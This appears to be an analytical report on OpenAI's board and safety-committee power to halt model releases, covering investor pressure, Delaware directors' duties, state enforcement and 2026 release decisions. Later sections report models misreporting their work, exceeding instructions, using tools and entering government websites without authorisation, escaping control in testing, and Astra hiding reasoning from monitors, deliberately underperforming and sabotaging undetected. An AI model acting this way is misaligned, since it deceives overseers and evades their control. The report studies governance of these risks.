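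One advantage of overlap is that committee members who also sit on the company's board can explain a refusal to their fellow directors and hear objections early. If the two boards shared no members, the company's directors might treat the committee as an outside opponent. If perhaps half of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, much of this benefit would remain, and the company's directors could not control the Foundation's votes by themselves.

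Kolter and Christiano are the best protected from company pressure. They have no seats on its board to lose, and Christiano clearly does not need leadership's approval for his opinions. In public lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that developers should probably slow down now, though he said he was speaking only for himself. His frankness makes it unlikely that he would back down just because executives were annoyed, but they could easily reply that he wanted to slow everything down before he saw the model. The committee would therefore have to give model-specific reasons that other members could defend without him.

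*OpenAI Report Card* shows that these conflicts exist but cites no case of the committee giving way because of them. It argues that a year of OpenAI's conduct proved the company would not put its mission before profit. As a judgment on the committee, that goes too far, because the committee's deliberations are private.

### What shareholders can do to the directors

OpenAI's investors have gained a power they lacked in 2023. Under the company's charter, as Not For Private Gain describes it, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors from the company's board. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors if the board consists only of the nine shared directors.

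Investors can remove directors only from the company's board, so they cannot use this power to cancel a halt ordered by the committee, which belongs to the Foundation. If shareholders removed three committee members from the company's board for stopping a release, all three would remain Foundation directors and could keep the release halted. The Foundation alone chooses the company's directors, so it could fill the vacancies with people who held the same views.

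Removing directors would also take a broad alliance of shareholders. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI's shares and Microsoft held about 27 per cent, leaving about 47 per cent for everyone else. If each share carries one vote, nobody could have reached the two-thirds needed to remove a director without the support of the Foundation or Microsoft. If the Foundation opposed a removal, investors would have needed about 90 per cent of the remaining shares. Both holdings are likely to shrink as OpenAI sells new shares, which will make removal easier.

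The threat could still influence the three committee members who appear to sit on both boards. A director may want to avoid a public campaign for their removal, even one that would probably fail, and may therefore prefer a milder condition to a halt. Investors can also apply pressure without votes. In 2023 they had no formal say over the board but helped bring Altman back.

### A foundation that gains from growth

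The Foundation's 26 per cent stake helps it protect its directors, but also gives it a reason to avoid refusals. The shares were worth about $130 billion in October 2025. If news of a halt reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper. Committee members would not lose the money themselves, but they would know the charity could have spent it on medical research or on protecting society from AI, the two causes to which it has promised $25 billion.

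This pressure is harder to resist than simple greed, because a director could sincerely think that the money serves the mission. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes OpenAI for removing an explicit reference to safety from the mission's wording, leaving a general aim of benefiting humanity. With a mission that broad, an executive can argue that a delayed model benefits nobody. But the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions should also exclude the Foundation's own financial gains, because the Foundation is a shareholder.

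The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's shares rise at least tenfold in value over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better, and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get, so outsiders can't tell how large the reward is.

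The one-month delays that Kolter has in mind would barely affect the warrant, so it gives directors little reason to fear them. Shares that rise tenfold in fifteen years grow by about 16.6 per cent a year. If a halt cost the company a month of growth, the shares would have to grow by about 16.7 per cent a year to reach the target on time. The incentive becomes serious only if refusals cause OpenAI to fall permanently behind its rivals, or if the shares are close to the target when the deadline approaches. Directors therefore have much more reason to fear refusing a whole generation of models.

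### A refusal before a stock market listing

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By December it was planning to list in 2027. The months before a listing resemble the weeks before the 2023 share sale, because employees and investors expect to be able to sell their shares soon, and a bad surprise could lower the price or postpone the sale. Halting a release during those months could therefore do much more damage than in a normal month.

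Brockman prepared staff for the change in a December memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's main measure of progress, according to Constantin's *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Under this measure, a dollar earned soon counts for more than a dollar earned later, so every delay lowers the score even if the sales eventually arrive. The effect of a one-month delay is small. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, it would reduce the value of Heron's $400 million by about $3 million. Calder's executives would worry more about missing a quarterly target or losing customers to a rival. Brockman also told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). A three-month safety delay would take up half of that time.

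Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* quotes him asking employees to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" and promising to build safety into all the company's work, so he did not tell them to put revenue before everything else. Asking them to resist such pressures is sensible, but employees will have figures to show whether they have followed the memo's instructions on revenue, and nothing comparable for the mission or safety.

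OpenAI's finances make investors harder to ignore. Press reports put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months and about 20 per cent below its internal target. NTV, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI was on course to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and would need another $40 billion in 2027. It had raised only $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted from a new funding round. OpenAI must therefore keep raising money from investors, who can ask about a halted model before they invest.

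A listing might also make refusals easier in one respect. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December that the company would hold back a model it thought was not ready, and that it must be able to promise this to customers, regulators and governments, according to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*. If OpenAI's prospectus explained that a committee of the Foundation could halt any release, even one within the company's own risk thresholds, investors could take that into account before buying and would have less reason to feel cheated when the committee used its power. A vague sentence about safety oversight would not be enough, because investors would need to know that a halt could last for months and could affect the company's most profitable model.

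Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, protects its board from investors more thoroughly. The founders hold a voting majority, and the trust can elect most of the directors. Once most of the founders have gone, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so that shareholders cannot replace all of it at once. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also now has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

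These rules would help Anthropic's directors if investors objected to a refusal, but would help them much less if the chief executive did. He and his sister, the company's president, are founders, and Anthropic used an exemption for companies controlled by a single holder to put her on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. In November 2023, OpenAI's investors had no votes over the board either, and the revolt that restored Altman began with the executives and staff.

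## What the law requires of directors and who can enforce it

Investors who cannot persuade directors to reverse a veto may sue them. Delaware law protects directors well if they hold back a profitable model, and almost as well if they consider a dangerous model's risks and release it anyway. Directors who never looked at the risks have less protection, but even then few people have the right to sue.

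### Whether directors may give up a billion dollars

Suppose Calder, the invented company, has finished Kestrel, a successor to Heron. Outside testers keep getting past Kestrel's filters, so the directors delay its release for six months. The delay costs Calder $1 billion, a tenth of its value. A shareholder who owns 3 per cent of the company, and has lost about $30 million, sues the directors.

If Calder were an ordinary corporation, a Delaware judge would begin with the business judgment rule. The judge presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that their decision served the company, and does not ask whether it was wise. A shareholder has to show that something was wrong with how the directors decided, for example that one of them owned shares in a rival or that they voted without reading anything. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware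 Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting without seeing the agreement. Calder's directors read the testers' reports and had good reason to fear lawsuits, so a judge would probably dismiss a shareholder's suit before trial.

In an ordinary corporation, directors must still justify a refusal by the interests of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of Craigslist defended a measure aimed at eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the site's public-spirited culture. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most disputes about directors' duties, ruled against them because directors of a for-profit corporation may not openly pursue a policy of giving up shareholder value. This makes it harder to justify refusing to release a dangerous model, since most of the harm may fall on strangers,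 as nine-tenths of Heron's expected damage would have. Directors who recorded that they had refused purely to spare strangers would have a weaker legal defense than directors who cited the risk of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customer trust, though a competent lawyer could almost always help them find a business reason.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors can be more open about their reasons. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. If Calder were such a company, its directors could write down that they had delayed Kestrel to protect strangers. They would meet their duties if they were informed, had no conflicting interest, and made a decision that some person of ordinary,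 sound judgment could approve.

The balancing requirement equally protects directors who approve a release. The statute does not rank the three interests, so Calder's directors could weigh the same test results against the same $1 billion and decide to launch Kestrel. Not For Private Gain raised this objection to OpenAI's plans in May 2025, arguing that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its charter provided otherwise.

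OpenAI Group's charter now does provide otherwise, but only for safety and security issues. On those issues, directors may consider only the mission, and the Delaware Department of Justice specified that this excludes the "pecuniary interests of stockholders". If Calder had this clause, its directors could not consider the $1 billion. A director who voted to end Kestrel's delay to recover the money would be breaching the charter, and the shareholder with 3 per cent would be suing the directors for disregarding a loss they were required to disregard.

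The clause limits the reasons directors may act on but does not require them to block any particular model. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so directors could lawfully release Kestrel if they sincerely decided that its medical uses outweigh its dangers, but not to keep customers from leaving for a rival. An outsider who saw only the launch could not tell which reason they had acted on.

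It is also unclear which decisions the clause covers, because OpenAI has not published a definition of "safety and security", an omission that Not For Private Gain criticized in September 2026. Kestrel's filters clearly qualify, but the budget for monitoring staff might not, and neither might a launch date that gives testers three weeks instead of six. The clause names the company's board and the members of the Safety and Security Committee, but not the executives who make the release decision. Sam Altman must ignore shareholders' profits when he votes on safety as a director, but the published wording does not settle whether he must also do so when he approves a release as chief executive.

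The committee's members have the most freedom to refuse because they act for the Foundation, a nonprofit without shareholders. OpenAI's founders wrote in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that the nonprofit was not organised for the private gain of any person, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

### The duty to keep watch

Delaware's nearest equivalent to a duty to prevent harm comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and settlements over illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders argued that its directors should have noticed. The Court of Chancery approved a modest settlement, but held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system that reports such problems to them. Directors can breach this duty either by setting up no reporting system at all or by consciously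 ignoring the warnings it produces. The Delaware Supreme Court later classed both as disloyalty, which is more serious than carelessness.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the duty more force. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its staff. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which showed no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no requirement that management report on it. Managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the minutes gave no sign that they had told the directors. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because the directors themselves had made no effort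 to oversee food safety, on which the whole company depended.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not regularly discuss the subject and had no channel for employees' safety complaints to reach directors. Management mentioned safety only when it chose to, and mostly in connection with production. For the purpose of deciding whether the case could continue, the judge also accepted that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of asking whether the aircraft was safe. The directors could therefore be liable both for having no system to monitor safety and for ignoring a warning.

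Both cases settled before trial, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Courts dismiss most *Caremark* claims much earlier. A shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were neglecting their job, usually from minutes and board papers before getting any other evidence. The claim also belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first explain why the current directors cannot be trusted to decide whether to bring it.

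Courts are also reluctant to hold directors liable under *Caremark* for misjudging a business risk if they did not let the company break the law. The SolarWinds case is the closest to AI. In 2020 Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software and used it to reach the company's customers. Shareholders complained that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. The directors' oversight may have been poor, but the court found no bad faith, because two committees were responsible for cybersecurity, one had received a briefing on it, and the directors had not allowed the company to violate any specific law.

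This duty exposes directors of AI companies to slightly more legal risk than it did before 2026. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework now breaks the law, so a shareholder can point to a legal violation as well as a bad business decision.

### Why an informed mistake is safer than ignorance

Suppose two versions of Calder's board both allow Kestrel's release in June, and in September someone uses the model in an attack that costs Calder $2 billion. One board spent a day on the decision, heard the testers warn that the filters were weak, and voted three to two in favour. The other had not discussed model safety in three years.

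A shareholder would find it harder to sue the board that heard the warning, even though that board knew more about the danger. Its members made an informed decision, so the business judgment rule applies. Even if a judge thought them careless, Calder's charter would probably excuse them from paying damages. Delaware has let companies adopt that protection since 1986, and most have. The protection does not cover bad faith, which a judge might infer from three years of board minutes that never mention safety.

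The informed board could still lose its protection if its members knew that the release was illegal, or if one of the three votes came from a director with a large stake in Kestrel's main customer. Otherwise, directors are not liable for an honest decision that turns out to be wrong. The law therefore gives them a good reason to form a safety committee, put models on the agenda and keep minutes, but hardly any reason to refuse a release. A board that hears a presentation every quarter and approves every model is fairly safe from liability.

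Any damages are also paid after the harm and go to the company. If Kestrel did $100 billion of damage to strangers but cost Calder nothing in lawsuits or lost sales, a shareholder would have nothing to recover.

On the present evidence, a suit against OpenAI Group's directors over the Hugging Face attack would be difficult. The Foundation had a safety committee, although a shareholder could argue that the company's own board should have had one too. No public account shows that the early warnings reached any director, and a shareholder would struggle to prove that directors ignored warnings they never received, so the failure to inform them also helps protect them. The directors are more exposed now because, like Boeing's directors after the first crash, they know what can go wrong. After another escape, they would have to show what they had done about it.

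### Who has the right to sue

| Who | What they can enforce | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder of the company | The duty to keep watch, on the company's behalf | Showing bad faith, usually from minutes alone |
| Shareholders who together own 2 per cent, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed | The duty to balance the three interests | A judge will accept almost any informed, disinterested decision |
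| The OpenAI Foundation | Both duties and the mission-only clause; it can also replace the company's directors | Nine of its eleven directors sit on the company's board |
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The duties of the Foundation's directors, and the commitments of October 2025 | Finding out why directors decided as they did |
| The public | None of these, although people can sue the company for their own injuries | Directors of a public benefit corporation owe them no enforceable duty |

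The 2 per cent rule, in section 367 of the Delaware statute, prevents all but the largest investors in a private company from suing to enforce the balance. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it reorganised, so a group of investors would have needed about $10 billion of shares to sue. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so a pension fund or a rich critic can now reach the threshold. The same would apply to OpenAI after its planned listing.

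Shareholders are also unlikely to sue for more caution. The mission-only clause excludes their profits, and a successful claim that directors had released Kestrel too soon would delay launches and reduce their returns. Some investors may care about preventing a catastrophe, or own so many other companies that they would lose money in one. But a shareholder who sues before anything has gone wrong will more often want the model released.

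This leaves the attorneys general as the main defenders of OpenAI's mission. Delaware's attorney general acts on behalf of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice described as "all of humanity". California's authority is less obvious because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. Citing California court decisions, a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation argues that the state's attorney general can protect a charity formed elsewhere if it built up its assets and does most of its work in California. OpenAI accepted California's authority when it signed the 2025 memorandum.

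Members of the public can only ask these officials to act. ArcaMax reported that EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition critical of the company, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleging self-dealing over Cerebras shares that Altman and others hold. Bonta can investigate the allegation or ignore it. California law also lets him authorize a private person to bring a charity case under his supervision.

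### What *Musk v. OpenAI* left open

Elon Musk sued as an early donor to enforce the nonprofit's purpose and lost. His defeat ended his own claims but settled little about anyone else's, because a judgment normally binds only the parties and neither attorney general brought the case. Musk had made California Attorney General Bonta a party, but Bonta asked to be dismissed, arguing that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had stated no claim against him, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). A federal trial judge's ruling also would not bind the state courts that would probably hear a charity case from either attorney general.

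The result offers, at most, guidance about donors. It does not establish that OpenAI has kept to its mission, and the attorneys general can still argue that OpenAI has not.

### What the 2025 agreements add

Before October 2025, an attorney general who objected to a release would have had to prove that the nonprofit's directors had breached their general duties. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the state specific promises it can enforce. If OpenAI abolished the committee's power to halt releases without telling the state, Bonta could go to court without proving such a breach. Both sides have agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court will hear disputes about the memorandum. Bonta also kept all his other legal powers, so he could still sue OpenAI on other grounds.

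Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That is probably right, but such a case would be hard to win. The memorandum guarantees that the committee can halt a release but doesn't specify when it must. Members who could show that they had read the evidence, considered only the mission and approved the model would have a good defence, since courts are generally reluctant to replace the judgment of a charity's directors with their own. The state would need evidence of a commercial motive, such as an email in which a member worried about the quarter's revenue.

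The remedies also have gaps. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must pay or do. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not to examine a model. He agreed not to oppose the reorganisation on condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If it had, he might regain the right to object, but a completed reorganisation with new investors would be extremely difficult to undo.

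OpenAI has published one promise that could oblige it to stop. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. Both states made the company adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

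Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause in September 2026, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack is weak evidence of a breach, since a director could consider only the mission and still fail to foresee the escape, and staff, not directors, appear to have made the decisions that led to it. The group's request for records of the committee's reasoning is more useful, because only such records could show whether anyone had considered financial interests.

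### What the two offices have done since July 2026

California has sued OpenAI over the attack, but not for breaking the 2025 agreement. Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He served a subpoena around the start of October as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware's justice department has also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026), but it does not appear to have brought a case.

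California Attorney General Bonta filed his suit on 16 November against both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. California could bring either claim against a company with no charitable mission, and both let the state challenge the testing itself without proving what any director was thinking.

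OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported the office's complaint that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents. If the complaint is fair, the regular meetings and "timely information" that OpenAI promised in 2025 have not been enough to keep the state informed.

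The fines would probably be small unless the court counted a large number of violations. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of those incidents as separate violations by each of the two defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total. Any penalty against the Foundation would also reduce the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect.

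The state's other requests could matter far more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could cover the testing of unreleased models, which may fall outside the committee's recorded power over releases. No court had ruled on either request when the suit was first reported. If the case continues, the state can demand internal documents, perhaps including the committee's minutes, and use them to decide whether it has a case against the Foundation's directors under charity law.

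## Whether a board veto has changed any release

There is no documented case of OpenAI's directors stopping, delaying or narrowing a release that leadership wanted. OpenAI has held models back, limited access to them and paused training, but it has publicly described these as decisions by the company or its executives and rarely mentioned the board. The Safety and Security Committee may have intervened privately. If it did, the evidence is probably in the committee's minutes, which California might obtain through its lawsuit.

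### What Kolter has said about using the power

In an interview published in November 2025, Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

Kolter's non-answer doesn't indicate whether the committee has ever intervened. If he said "never" while that was true and declined to answer after an intervention, his refusal would reveal it. A chair who wants to keep the committee's work confidential therefore has to decline every time.

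Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements with California and Delaware largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the committee could have intervened in any release during the year before the interview, but Kolter did not say whether it had.

By mid-September 2026, he had also not commented publicly on that summer's security incidents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. OpenAI did not respond to a question about his view of the company's approach to safety. The report describes the committee as having the final decision on releases such as GPT-6 Astra, but it does not claim that the committee voted on Astra.

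### Who decided, and on what ground

Showing that directors overruled leadership requires evidence that leadership had approved a release and that directors then changed it. None of OpenAI's best-known cases includes evidence of both.

| Case | Who announced it | Stated ground | Board's reported part |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, September 2024 | OpenAI | No delay announced | The committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment |
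| Open-weight model delayed, July 2025 | Altman | More safety tests before an irreversible step | None |
| GPT-6 Astra slowed, August 2026 | OpenAI | It might have Critical hacking ability | None |
| Training paused, August 2026 | OpenAI | Research environments needed stronger safeguards | None |
| GPT-6 Astra released in stages, September 2026 | OpenAI | Safeguards sufficient, with limits on advanced hacking | None |
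| Training paused again, September 2026 | OpenAI | Agents had exceeded their instructions | None |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | OpenAI, through its head of safety systems | More deception and unauthorised action | None |

The o1 review is the clearest public example of directors examining a particular model. OpenAI reported that the committee reviewed both the test results and the criteria for judging whether o1 was fit to launch. Reviewing the criteria is useful because a model can pass every test if the pass mark is low enough. But OpenAI did not report whether the committee asked for any changes.

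The review also shows little about how an independent committee behaves, because the committee still included Altman and several employees when OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. The nonprofit's directors signed the document that set up the independent committee three days later.

In July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. He wrote on X that the company needed time for additional safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August, about three weeks late. Kolter says his committee can request short, conditional delays like this one. Altman may have decided on the delay himself or at the committee's request, and his announcement would probably have read the same either way.

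Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 was suspended for about 18 days. Anthropic's executives can restrict or withdraw a model without a board vote, so neither case by itself shows that the directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust overruled anyone.

### GPT-6 Astra and the training pauses

OpenAI decided overnight to pause internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It did not mention any involvement by its directors.

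A rule written in advance may have done more than any veto to slow the release of OpenAI's Astra model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government does not seem to have ordered the delay either. But leadership still had to decide that the evidence met the rule, and later that the safeguards were good enough to proceed.

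OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The company first offered the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people doing defensive security work. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

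According to the same document, Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, a result that a worried director might have wanted to discuss. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI noted that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and it added monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools.

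Reasonable directors could have approved the release on that evidence, since Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave even though it could hide misbehaviour better. They could also have asked for another month. Nobody with the power to stop the release did so, but OpenAI has not published what the committee thought.

New products can also change what an existing model does. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's safety documentation. It covers "dots", agents that use Astra and run continuously. The committee's power covers "AI systems" as well as models, so it could presumably halt such a product, but the record of model releases would not show whether the committee had considered this.

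The training pauses affected more of OpenAI's work than halting one release would have. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had never paused any AI development over safety before. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed the decision with reporters.

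In September, after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without authorisation, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company as promising to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It is unclear who would decide to end the pause, since "we" could mean Altman, the safety staff or the committee.

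The committee's recorded power is to halt releases, so it is unclear whether the directors could have ordered either training pause on their own. Leadership can both halt a release, which affects one model, and pause training, which can delay every later model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest thing in the record to a veto, because the company had planned to launch the model in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Since the public might have learned of the decision later or not at all without the newspaper's report, the record probably omits some models that leadership or directors stopped quietly.

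According to the Journal's report, as relayed by the Greek site Reporter.gr, internal tests had found that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, sometimes giving inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It was also more likely to go beyond its instructions without checking with the user, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, but that a very persistent model may ignore a limit it should respect. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than its predecessor but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authority.

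Beaumont calls the decision a delay. Other accounts say OpenAI cancelled the release and turned to the safety of later, more capable models. The difference matters because Kolter describes the committee's power as holding a model until leadership has fixed it, while OpenAI apparently decided not to release this one at all.

None of these reports identifies who made the final decision. Jain explained it publicly, and Beaumont reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns, but the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the committee could each have had the main role. Deception and unauthorised action are outside the three areas in which OpenAI sets capability thresholds. The agreements with the two states let the committee halt a model for this sort of reason, so it would have had clear authority to overrule leadership if they had wanted to go ahead.

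Paul Christiano had joined the committee 19 days earlier. OpenAI had also just paused training, its own researchers were worried, and its executives were due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety. Any of these other circumstances could explain the decision without the committee's involvement.

Withholding the model also hurt OpenAI's business less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only 25 days and customers already had a new and very capable model. OpenAI still gave up the chance to present Astra's successor at the next day's developer conference. That is some evidence that leadership will accept a commercial cost for safety, but a better test would be whether it withheld a model that OpenAI badly needed to catch up with a rival.

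### Four explanations for a veto with no recorded use

The committee could have influenced releases without voting to halt one. Leadership might prepare more carefully, or drop a doubtful plan, because it expects the directors to object. OpenAI seems to have been more careful in 2026 about what it released than about how it tested models internally. This fits that explanation, because the committee's power over releases is much clearer than its power over internal testing. But companies also have ordinary reasons to be more careful with products, such as the risk of lawsuits and lost customers.

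A veto deters a company's leadership only if they believe the directors would use it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper about control over frontier AI, similarly argues that a regulator's warning has little force if its recipient knows that an order will never follow. OpenAI's executives may have private reasons to take the committee seriously, but the public evidence is limited to its written powers and the events of 2023, when directors used a drastic power and had to back down.

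The committee might instead influence releases through private requests. A member could ask for stronger filters and leadership could agree, and the public would see only the finished product. This fits Kolter's description of the committee's work and would explain why he won't discuss it. Directors did discuss Mikita Balesni's safety work with him before OpenAI dismissed him, but Korbak and colleagues describe that work as concerning industry-wide commitments to keep models monitorable, not a particular release.

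Private requests can also fail in the most serious cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse. Its Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A committee that always settled for better filters could make the same mistake with a model that no filter could make safe.

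A third explanation is that leadership and the committee want the same things. In his statement on joining the board, Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members, the rest of the board and leadership took the risks. Leadership's decisions in August and September also suggest that the two sides agree. If so, the veto imposes little burden for now and would become valuable if leadership's standards fell.

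But leadership may have adopted those standards under pressure from elsewhere. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development. An executive who slows down to keep staff, or to avoid new laws, may speed up again once the pressure eases.

Finally, the veto may do nothing. The committee may hear about a release after leadership has in effect decided, ask a few questions and let it through. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI has not publicized a successful intervention, though it had good reason to. Two states had made the committee central to their agreements with the company, and a clear example would have shown that the arrangement worked.

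A rough calculation shows how strongly OpenAI's silence suggests that the committee did not prompt the five delays and pauses in the table. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the committee prompted all five or none, and assumes that OpenAI would publicly credit the committee for 30 per cent of the delays it prompted. The chance that all five would go uncredited is then about 17 per cent (0.7⁵) if the committee prompted them, and 100 per cent if it did not. The reader's estimate of the chance that the committee prompted them would therefore fall from 50 to about 14 per cent.

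That overstates the evidence, because the five silences are not independent. If OpenAI decided once whether to discuss the committee's part and applied that decision every time, the five count as one, and the chance falls only to about 41 per cent. If the company never discusses the committee's interventions, as Kolter's answer suggests, the silence is not evidence.

### What would tell the explanations apart

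OpenAI's internal records could do much better than its announcements, provided they had reliable dates.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The veto deters | Leadership changes launch plans before briefing the committee, and gives a likely refusal as a reason |
| The committee makes private requests | Plans change after the committee meets, and its minutes record what members asked for |
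| Leadership shares its standards | Leadership proposes delays first, for safety reasons that have nothing to do with the committee |
| The veto does nothing | The committee hears late or asks little, and plans stay the same even when members have doubts |

More than one explanation could be right, since the committee might improve one release and miss a problem in the next. One case in which members doubted a release that leadership wanted to launch would be more informative than ten in which everyone agreed.

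One such disagreement may already be forming over how easily OpenAI's models can be monitored. In their October letter to the committee, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI not to pursue developments that would make its models even harder to monitor. OpenAI denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns, but agreed that advanced models should remain monitorable, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές*. If OpenAI's next model is harder to monitor than Astra and leadership wants to release it, the committee will have to decide whether that principle justifies blocking the release.

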